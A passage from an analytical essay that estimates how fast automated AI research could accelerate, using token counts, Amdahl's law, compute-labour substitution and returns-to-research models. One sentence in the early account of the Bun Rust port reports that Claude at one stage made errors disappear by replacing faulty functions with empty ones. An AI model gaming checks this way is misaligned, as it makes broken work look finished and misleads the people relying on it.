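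By that guess, the port finished about 33 times sooner than the team would have. Very little of this came from faster work by each copy. A year has 8,760 hours and an engineer works perhaps 2,000 of them, so working through nights and weekends gives a factor of 4.4. Sixty-four copies are 21 times as many workers as three engineers. To get from these two factors to 33, each copy need only have done about a third as much per hour as an engineer:

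4.4 × 21 × 0.36 ≈ 33.

Since 64 was the peak number of copies, the average copy did somewhat better than this.

The token counts support the same conclusion. The project used 690 million output tokens, or about 11 a second for each of 64 copies, far below the 68 or so that Er's comparison implies for Fable 5. At 68 tokens a second, 64 copies could have written everything in less than two days. One copy writing nonstop at that speed would have taken 117 days, or 2,800 hours, compared with 6,000 hours for the three engineers. Even with no waiting, it would have done about twice as much work per hour as one engineer.

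Much of the time went on checking whether the code worked. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies translated the code in about two days and took roughly another 12 hours to fix the compiler errors, which Sumner counted at about 16,000. Most of the remaining time went on tests and on repairs for each platform. Along the way, copies overwrote each other's work, a slow disk froze the machine for minutes at a time, and at one stage Claude made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones.

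Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and nobody timed a human team on the same job. The task also suited AI unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, whereas few research projects begin with a complete description of the answer. Many copies of the AI could work side by side on the program's 1,448 files. The existing tests made about a million checks, though they still missed 19 faults, all of which the team has since fixed.

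The heaviest users of AI also get more out of it by running copies in parallel. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June the top 1% of the company's own users were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Since a day has only 24 hours, at least three agents must have been running at once.

### Twenty million researchers

With the whole of a developer's computers, the number of copies could be enormous. Chan and colleagues' estimate of at least millions of researcher equivalents comes from a short division. They reckon that OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Then

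10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researcher equivalents. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the number of tokens per day of research, which gives a range from two million to 200 million.

The method follows Epoch AI's October 2025 calculation, which estimated seven million workers of all kinds, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The range is wide partly because Epoch AI combined two definitions of a day's work. Defining it as 240,000 tokens of human thought gives 80 million workers, while defining it by the tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. The older method of dividing a company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000.

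The Bun port provides a rough check on Chan and colleagues' figure. Three engineers work a total of about 750 days in a year, so Claude wrote about 920,000 tokens for each day of human work it replaced. This is within a factor of two of their figure, but it relies on Sumner's guess and excludes the far larger number of tokens that the copies read.

The 20 million researcher equivalents could come from fewer fast copies or more slow ones. At 100 tokens a second each, about 1.2 million copies running at once would produce 10¹³ tokens a day. Each would do 17 researcher-days of work every day, because it would run for 24 hours instead of eight and work nearly six times as fast as a person. Alternatively, 20 million copies could each do one researcher-day of work per day at only six tokens a second. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that it "glossed over" how fast the systems run. Whether extra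 copies can make up for a lack of speed depends on how much of the research can be done in parallel.

The number also depends on a system with expert ability needing no more computing power than today's systems, and on the company using all of this capacity for research and none for customers. If an expert system needed ten times as much computing power, 20 million would become two million.

The same token counts give an estimate of speed. The table shows how many times faster than a person a model would finish eight hours of research, assuming no waiting and no failed attempts.

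| Tokens per day of research | At 100 tokens a second | At 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 58 | 430 |
| 500,000 | 5.8 | 43 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

On the central estimate, a human-level AI with today's ordinary output speed would have a speed advantage over people of about 6 times, and one on the fastest frontier service about 43 times. Waiting and failures would lower both figures. Nothing in the table supports a speed advantage in the thousands with current technology.

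### The speeds in two scenarios

Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to start at about five times human speed, based on GPT-4's output when it was new. He calculated that by 2027 a leading developer's chips could do the work of 100 million human researchers. The company could then run fewer copies at higher speed. He relied on an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a developer can replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast by arranging the calculation differently across chips. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces each group of 125. The company would then have about a million copies at around 100 times human speed, but total output would fall to a fifth.

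This would be a very cheap way to gain speed, since each token would cost five times as much but arrive 25 times sooner. Commercial services seem to offer less speed for the money. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for its fast mode, and the later fast mode for Opus 4.8 reached only about 150 tokens a second in Er's comparison. Prices reflect profit and scarce capacity as well as cost, but a 25-fold speedup would have meant thousands of tokens a second unless the ordinary model was extremely slow.

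Situational Awareness also predicts that the automated researchers will soon use better algorithms to make themselves ten or a hundred times faster. As a precedent, Aschenbrenner cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came out a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times faster, and did about as well on reasoning benchmarks. He expected 100 million automated researchers working at 100 times human speed soon after automation began.

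The hundredfold figure is less impressive than it looks because he defines human speed as 100 tokens a minute. A hundred times that is 167 tokens a second. Sonnet 5.5 comes close to this in ordinary use, and GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's chips is more than four times faster. An AI producing 167 tokens a second would be about ten times as fast as a person by Chan and colleagues' central estimate of the tokens in a day of research.

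*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, uses lower multiples. In March 2027, its leading company has the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed. By September, it has 300,000 copies of a more capable system thinking at about 50 times human speed, so each copy does about a year's thinking every week. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, thinking 50 times faster than a person requires about 870 tokens a second. That speed is not far above the fastest frontier service today, but the scenario requires it for hundreds of thousands of copies at once, with very little waiting.

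### A slow and costly first system

All these estimates start from models that companies have already made efficient enough to sell. The first human-level AI might be much slower. Developers now tend to reach new levels of ability by using nearly all the computing power they have, whereas Vinge expected hardware to run ahead of software. Er notes that larger models respond more slowly because they need more computation and more movement of data. Developers also get their best results by letting a model reason for longer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports that the model, at its highest effort setting, takes 19.1 minutes per task, against a median of 12.5 for comparable models, and 208 seconds to begin its answer, against a median of 15.

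A system in 2030 might match a skilled researcher only by writing five million tokens for each eight-hour day of human work. At 50 tokens a second, that would take it about 28 hours. It would meet the definition of human-level AI, so the lag would be counted from its arrival, but it would have no speed advantage over people.

The usual reply is that prices are falling. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, who found that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Better hardware accounted for part of the fall, and better software for a substantial part. If a day of research cost $25,000 when human-level AI arrived, it would cost about $300 two years later even at the slowest of these rates.

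Prices fall for a level of ability that some model has already reached, but the newest models can cost more than their predecessors. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't refute the reply, because the argument for 2035 allows a few years after human-level AI arrives for newer models to overtake it. A bigger problem is that the rates of decline come from benchmarks, which developers can aim for directly. The price of months of research may not fall as quickly as the price of solving a set of mathematics problems.

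A lower price doesn't always mean more speed. A company can cut prices by serving more users in each batch, which makes the model slower for all of them. A smaller model that does the same work is both cheaper and faster, because the chips have fewer weights to read for each token. A model that needs fewer tokens also finishes sooner, even when each token costs more. Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third of Sol's tokens on coding tasks but cost about 15% more per task.

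Suppose the slow system arrives at the end of 2030 with a speed advantage of 0.3, and its speed then triples every year while its price falls ninefold. It would reach a tenfold advantage in early 2034, leaving less than two years for a Singularity by the end of 2035. A system that started at six times human speed would reach tenfold in about six months. In the meantime, the slow system's developer would still have many workers. Even at five million tokens per day of research, Chan and colleagues' figure of 10¹³ tokens a day would supply two million researcher equivalents, each slower than the person it replaced.

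## How much of the thinking speed reaches research

Suppose people spend 100 days on a research project, 80 of them thinking, reading and writing code and 20 waiting for experiments to finish. A human-level AI that thinks, reads and writes code 50 times as fast needs 1.6 days for that work. The experiments still take 20 days, so the whole project takes 21.6 days. The AI therefore finishes the project 4.6 times as fast as people do, which is less than a tenth of its 50-fold speedup in thinking, reading and writing code.

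In general, let w be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting, and let s be the AI's speed advantage on everything else. Then

research speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

| Speed advantage on the thinking (s) | w = 0.05 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

The first row is close to what Chan and colleagues' token counts imply for a human-level AI at today's ordinary output speed. The speed-up can't exceed 1/w, however large s becomes. If a fifth of the time is spent waiting, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person gets a speed-up of 4.6. Thinking a thousand times as fast would raise that only to 5.0, while halving the wait would raise it to 8.6.

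Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces it to a 1967 result about parallel computers and applies it to people working with AI.

People overlook some of their waiting because it happens overnight. A researcher who works for eight hours, starts a 16-hour run in the evening and reads the results the next morning never sits idle. An AI would do the eight hours of work in ten minutes but still wait 16 hours for the run, so it would complete each cycle only about 1.5 times as fast. In this case w is two-thirds, although the researcher might estimate it as zero.

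Waiting for people also slows research, and governments might add to the wait on purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally.

### Thinking instead of testing

The formula assumes that the AI carries out the same plan as the people it replaces, but a fast thinker would probably choose a different one. For a person, an extra day of planning saves time only if it removes more than a day of waiting. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast could do the same planning in about half an hour, so it would save time even by removing only an hour of waiting. The AI could look for errors before starting a run, work out which of ten experiments would be most informative, or learn more from old results.

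The speed-up depends on how well extra thinking can replace testing. Suppose a project takes people 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for tests. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast (s = 50) and follows the same plan needs 51 days, a speed-up of 2.0. If each doubling of the thinking halves the waiting, the AI's best plan is to do about eight times as much thinking. That takes it eight days and leaves a little over six days of waiting, for a speed-up of 7.0. If each doubling cuts the waiting by only a tenth, the AI's best plan takes about 44 days, a speed-up of 2.2.

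The objection is therefore right that w doesn't set a fixed limit, but even the generous assumption leaves most of the AI's speed unused.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, from 1988, in which people with a faster computer can give it a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. During a 50-day wait, an AI with s = 50 could do 2,500 days of extra thinking, perhaps on problems that need no experiments. This would speed up AI progress only if such problems are important and still unsolved.

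*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) presents an economic model of research in any field. In the model, AI's effect on research depends on three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The first two roughly correspond to 1 − w and s. Researchers know the least about the third, which is how hard it is to make up for a shortage of one input with more of another.

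### Seventeen seconds each

In AI research, most of the waiting is for computers. Developers test a new training method on small models, then on larger ones, before using it in a model they intend to release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists, cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training runs of released models. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models.

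A very large AI workforce would have to share this computing. Suppose that 4,000 human researchers use a company's experimental computers today, and 20 million AI researchers replace them. For every day of computing time each person had, each AI would get about 17 seconds. The company could think far more about which experiments to run and how to interpret them, but it could not run more of them.

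AI researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share must have been 1% or less at the start. The company evidently found the tradeoff worthwhile.

More chips would shorten the wait to run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, but the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Researchers can run more experiments every year if useful ones can stay the same size, but they may be able to run fewer if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

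### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing in AI research. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the amount of computing used for research and its price.

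The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily companies swap labour for computing. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use σ% more computing per worker. If σ is above 1, labour and computing are substitutes, and a growing AI workforce can keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the stock of chips eventually limits the speedup. If σ is zero, extra labour without extra computing achieves nothing.

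Whitfill and Wu fitted two models. The first uses total research computing and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can easily replace computing. The second measures research computing by how many experiments it could run at close to the scale of the company's largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would add nothing without more experiments.

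The same history can support both answers. Suppose that wages stay the same, the price of computing halves, and a company triples its computing per worker. That is a strong response to the lower price, and σ comes out at about 1.6. But suppose also that the company's largest models have become ten times bigger. A near-frontier experiment, meaning one close to that size, now costs five times as much as before. The company runs only 30% as many per worker, but spends more on them in total. It has cut the number of experiments by a smaller factor than their price rose, as if they were hard to replace, and σ comes out at about 0.75.

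To see what is at stake, suppose that a company multiplies its research labour by m and keeps its computing fixed. If computing accounts for a share c of research spending, the same type of model multiplies research effort by

[c + (1 − c) × m^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

or by m^(1 − c) when σ is exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so c is about two-thirds. The table shows the effect of a thousand times as much labour.

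| σ | Basis for the value | Research effort is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near-frontier experiments | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 2.4 |
| 0.89 | Total computing, with prices calculated differently | 5.7 |
| 1 | Dividing line | 10 |
| 2.58 | Total computing | about 170 |

The manufacturing figure comes from a 2014 study of labour and capital. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that complementarity this strong would be enough to halt a software-only Singularity. Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, but Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

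The figure of 0.89 comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's own checks, in which recalculating the price of computing lowers the first model's estimate from 2.58, well above the dividing line, to slightly below it. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar to the main ones, and the second model's estimates do stay near or below zero throughout. But the first model's checks make the evidence that labour can easily replace computing weaker than its main estimate suggests.

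The second model has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct measurements of research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This effectively fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which the model is supposed to study. They acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time, though a ratio that was wrong by the same factor throughout would leave both estimates unchanged.

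Whitfill and Wu don't say which model is right. Both also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' later paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The choice between the two models depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large AI models. Chan and colleagues give reasons on both sides. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better methods might extend this. But some improvements help only at large scale, and researchers can't learn much about how to train a better reasoner from a model too small to reason at all. A developer with abundant AI researchers and few chips might therefore aim for a smaller model. If its training runs were a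 tenth of the size, it could run ten times as many full-sized tests. It would give up the benefits of scale, but faster progress at the smaller size might make up for them.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies could learn more cheaply by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though this would cost more. Either method would be more informative than 27 estimates built from job advertisements and rental prices.

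### A limit on working side by side

Adding researchers can fail to speed up progress even when each has all the computing it needs. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models don't account for this. A second factory doubles output even if it makes the same product as the first, but two teams that make the same discovery have still made only one. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

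The standard models allow for some of this loss. In these models, each doubling of the workforce might, for instance, raise the pace of research by 23%. But the same percentage applies to every doubling, so a millionfold increase makes research about 64 times faster, and the pace can rise without limit. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

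He therefore adds what he calls "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once. In his model, the scarcer of the two, researchers or this technology, limits useful research effort. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. An accurate simulator of a production line would be another, because it would let engineers test many changes at the same time.

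If these tools improve at least as quickly as the AI workforce grows, the standard models' conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly but still faster than AI technology itself, Trammell still expects an explosion, but a slower one. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case is closest to the truth. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed period and seeing when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

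AI researchers may work together better than people because copies can start with the same knowledge, share code and records at once, and join a project without months of training. Coordination weighs heavily on human teams, since the number of pairs who might need to talk grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Trammell accepts that automation could bring a large one-time improvement, but he argues that there would still be a limit, even if a much higher one. Copies also tend to think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually.

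Faster thinking avoids part of this limit. Suppose a research programme can keep only 10,000 workers usefully busy at once. If it has 20 million AI researchers working at human speed, all but 10,000 add nothing. But if each of those 10,000 does 17 days of human work a day, as Chan and colleagues estimate it could at 100 tokens a second, the programme gets 170,000 days of human work a day without having to divide the project further. This is a strong reason to prefer a few fast copies to many slow ones.

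But faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. Trammell explains in a summary of his work that training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let more experiments run at once, but shortening any one experiment takes technological advances such as faster chips. So a fast AI workforce avoids much of the difficulty of dividing up the thinking, but the waiting share w still limits it.

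### A company that works one week a year

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much worse an AI company would do if its researchers were much slower than today's.

They compare three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none of them better than the median at a leading company, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all as good as the best in the world, and 50 years. It represents a company whose AI researchers each work 50 times as fast as a person, including the gain from working around the clock. By Chan and colleagues' central estimate, working at that speed requires about 290 tokens a second, three times the ordinary speed of Claude Opus 5.5.

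Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. He argues that if going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp speeds up research at least tenfold, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by about as much. His best guess for this second step is a factor of 20. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be much slower than a normal company, but AutomatedCorp hardly faster, has to explain why extra speed happens to stop helping at the speed of today's researchers.

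The most important explanation is that computing and labour may be complements. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a farm that would produce much less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Under the formula for research effort, with σ at 0.7 and computing at two-thirds of spending, a company that lost nine-tenths of its research labour would work 2.8 times more slowly, while one with ten times as much labour would work only 1.7 times faster. The slowdown and the speedup are equal only if σ is exactly 1. Chan and colleagues make a milder version of the same argument, that AI progress would slow dramatically if researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This is probably true, but if computing and labour are strong complements, it would be true even if faster researchers made little difference.

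Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the industry is unlikely to be at any special balance point. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and it kept producing results. They also imagine aliens whose researchers are 50 times slower than ours and no better than our median researcher. The aliens could worry that faster researchers would hardly help them. They would be wrong, because working at our speed would be an improvement for them, and we may be making the same mistake about researchers faster than us.

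The argument from past growth is much stronger if research depends on total computing than if it depends on near-frontier experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in computing may have allowed few extra experiments of that kind, because the largest models grew too. The industry also had more than a decade to adapt to its growing supply of chips, while SlowCorp has had none. Today's largest training runs take longer than SlowCorp's entire week, and it has far more chips than its staff know how to use. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have built different tools and would do better. The gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp may therefore exaggerate how much speed helps, although AutomatedCorp would have plenty of time to reorganise itself.

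Greenblatt and Lifland allow for some differences between the two steps. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, because each extra worker adds less than the one before. They estimate that each change alters the pace of research about threefold. They also concede that people may do unusually badly with only a week, because they lose much of it getting started, and that having a few excellent researchers may matter more than making everyone excellent.

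Under the waiting formula, research can speed up by the factor of 20 only if waiting falls below 5% of the time that research takes today, however fast the AI thinks. If nights and weekends are already full of experiments, AutomatedCorp would have to replace most of them with thought or with much shorter tests. This seems possible for work such as making a program run faster on a chip, which an AI can check in minutes. It seems less likely for new model designs, which may show their value only after weeks of training. If progress depended equally on both kinds of work, with w at 0.05 for the quick work and 0.5 for the slow, an AI with s = 50 would speed up research overall only 3.5 times.

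Even if research became 20 times faster, AI progress would speed up by less, because some progress comes from larger computers. If AutomatedCorp's research speeds up more than 20-fold, Greenblatt and Lifland expect at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in the first year.

### From faster tasks to more research

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI helps researchers considerably, but much less than its speed on individual tasks would imply. Cunningham and colleagues collected several measures. In a METR survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported a gain of roughly four times from Claude Mythos Preview. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

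None of these is a measure of research. More lines of code don't necessarily mean more useful code, and an AI can easily write long programs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a 2025 trial in which AI reduced engineers' productivity. Even a true fourfold gain in labour would speed up research by much less if computing stayed the same. If computing made up two-thirds of spending, research would be 1.6 times as fast at σ = 1 and about 1.8 times as fast at Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ.

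In tests of AI research skills, models generally beat people who have eight to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making code run as fast as possible, but they often fail at complex debugging, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Optimisation problems have a quick, clear measure of success, so they show what a fast AI can do when w is small. Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI systems working alone on such problems may soon run out of easy improvements.

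Choosing what to try next is closer to the skill that would let thinking replace experiments. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This gives some support to the view that AI could avoid wasted runs, but the comparison doesn't measure how many runs a better choice would save. A study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in judgement and execution.

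These results all come from companies where people still do part of the work, so they are a poor guide to what full automation would bring. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. If that work took up 26% of working time and AI did it all instantly, research and development would go only 1.35 times faster, because the other 74% would take as long as before. At 90% the speedup would be 10 times, and at 99% it would be 100 times if nobody ever had to wait for an experiment. A small gain today is therefore consistent with either a very large gain later or one that stops at two or five times, because companies that still depend on people's work can't yet tell how much waiting for computers would slow full automation.

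## Whether AI-driven research would keep accelerating

Suppose AI takes over all of a company's research at the end of 2030, and the next doubling of its software's quality takes one month. If the AI workforce then stays as it is, later doublings take longer, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. On one estimate of how quickly improvements get harder, each doubling takes about twice as long as the last, so six doublings would take 63 months and end in the spring of 2036. But more efficient software can also enlarge the workforce by letting the same chips run more copies of the AI. If those copies join the research, then under the same set of estimates the second doubling takes 23 days, the third takes 18, and all the doublings, however many there are, take little more than four months in total.

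Automation gives research a single boost that gradually fades unless the workforce keeps growing, in which case each gain can bring the next one sooner. At the current pace of efficiency improvements, Chan and colleagues expect a fully automated workforce to grow a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### Effort against difficulty

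Economists have a standard model of this contest between growing effort and growing difficulty. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

The number λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the speedup is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The number β measures how quickly software gets harder to improve as it gets better. If β is 1, the same researchers improve software at half the percentage rate once it is twice as good.

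When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that a gain in ability adds to the effective workforce in the same proportion, which they admit is questionable. E is then a constant multiple of A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β),

where c is a constant. The percentage growth rate is cA^(λ − β), so each doubling of A multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1.

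This ratio, the returns to research effort (r), is also the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If quality doubles 1.4 times while cumulative effort doubles once, r is 1.4. Economists can therefore estimate r from the work of human researchers, before AI has automated anything.

The exponent 1 + λ − β is Moravec's p. Ord calls it r, but here r always means λ/β. The exponent and the ratio both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.25.

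### Ten times faster in 17 months

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, suggest acceleration, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which would mislead if, for instance, much of the progress came from neighbouring fields growing at a different rate.

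Chan and colleagues average the three sets of central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements are making training more efficient. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the time needed is

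4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

In the model, if full automation came at the end of 2030, AI progress would pass ten times its present pace in the spring of 2032 and become infinitely fast two months later. The model must therefore become inaccurate around then, but a Singularity in the narrow sense requires only the acceleration before that point.

The result is very sensitive to r. The table keeps β at 1 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

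| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | never | – |
| 1.0 | 100% | never | – |
| 1.1 | 93% | 5 years | 10 billion times |
| 1.2 | 87% | 2 years 7 months | 100,000 times |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 370 times |
| 1.9 | 54% | 9 months | 13 times |

A value of r just above 1 therefore does little to support the claim about 2035. At r = 1.1, a process that began at the end of 2030 would barely reach a Singularity by the end of 2035, and only if software could become ten billion times better on the same chips. At r = 1.9, a thirteenfold improvement would be enough.

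Even with the same r, the lag can vary with λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that researchers get in each other's way and that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and β falls to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.5, again with the same r, it takes 44 months. If Trammell is right that extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, λ would fall as the workforce grew.

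### What the 17 months leave out

The example omits the initial speedup from automating research, which would shorten the lag. Its first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the pace of human researchers now, as if a workforce of millions would start out no faster than one of thousands. If automation immediately made research five times as fast, every period in the example would shrink to a fifth, and the further tenfold gain would take about three and a half months.

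It also omits most of what would slow research down. Chan and colleagues leave out any shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle whether a shortage of computing power would slow research. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of AI progress. Developers have begun to replace it by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method suits AI research well because an agent can change a program, run it and measure the result, whereas a biology experiment may take weeks and require a laboratory.

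Historical estimates of r are also biased, because researchers improved their software while computing power was growing very rapidly, and some of their best ideas may have worked only because of that growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers might find fewer such ideas, and r would be lower than history suggests. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Once AI reached that limit, automated research could not raise its abilities further until the developer had more chips.

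Other omissions may make estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and making AI researchers more capable may speed up research more than adding more of them. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

### Eth and Davidson's case

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI automated all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months when they wrote, a compromise between studies of training, which suggest about eight months, and an informal analysis of running costs, which suggests about four. They guess that a vast automated workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two.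 Whether the doubling time kept falling would then depend on r, a measure of the returns to software research.

Eth and Davidson start with Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for reducing the data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition because it uses the same kind of neural networks as today's leading systems. They then raise their estimate to roughly 1 to 4, perhaps doubling it for improvements made after the main training and doubling it again for new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss. Finally, they reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 because the fixed stock of chips would limit experiments.

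The final range has 1 in the middle, and the adjustments are guesses, most of them larger than the gap between the original estimates and 1. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming hardware stays constant and nobody intervenes to prevent it.

They also show that progress could be rapid for a while even if r were below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to how much leading systems were improving each year when they wrote, including gains from better and more numerous chips. In a more extreme case, where the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9, AI would make about five years of progress in the first year, one and a half in the second and one in the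 third. That first year comes close to a narrow Singularity, although each doubling already takes longer than the last.

If r is 3, the first doubling takes 30 days, the second 19 and the third 12, and the whole series would end within three months. No plausible stock of ideas could sustain the whole series, but the first six doublings would take only about eleven weeks, compared with three years at one doubling every six months.

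### Thorstad's objections

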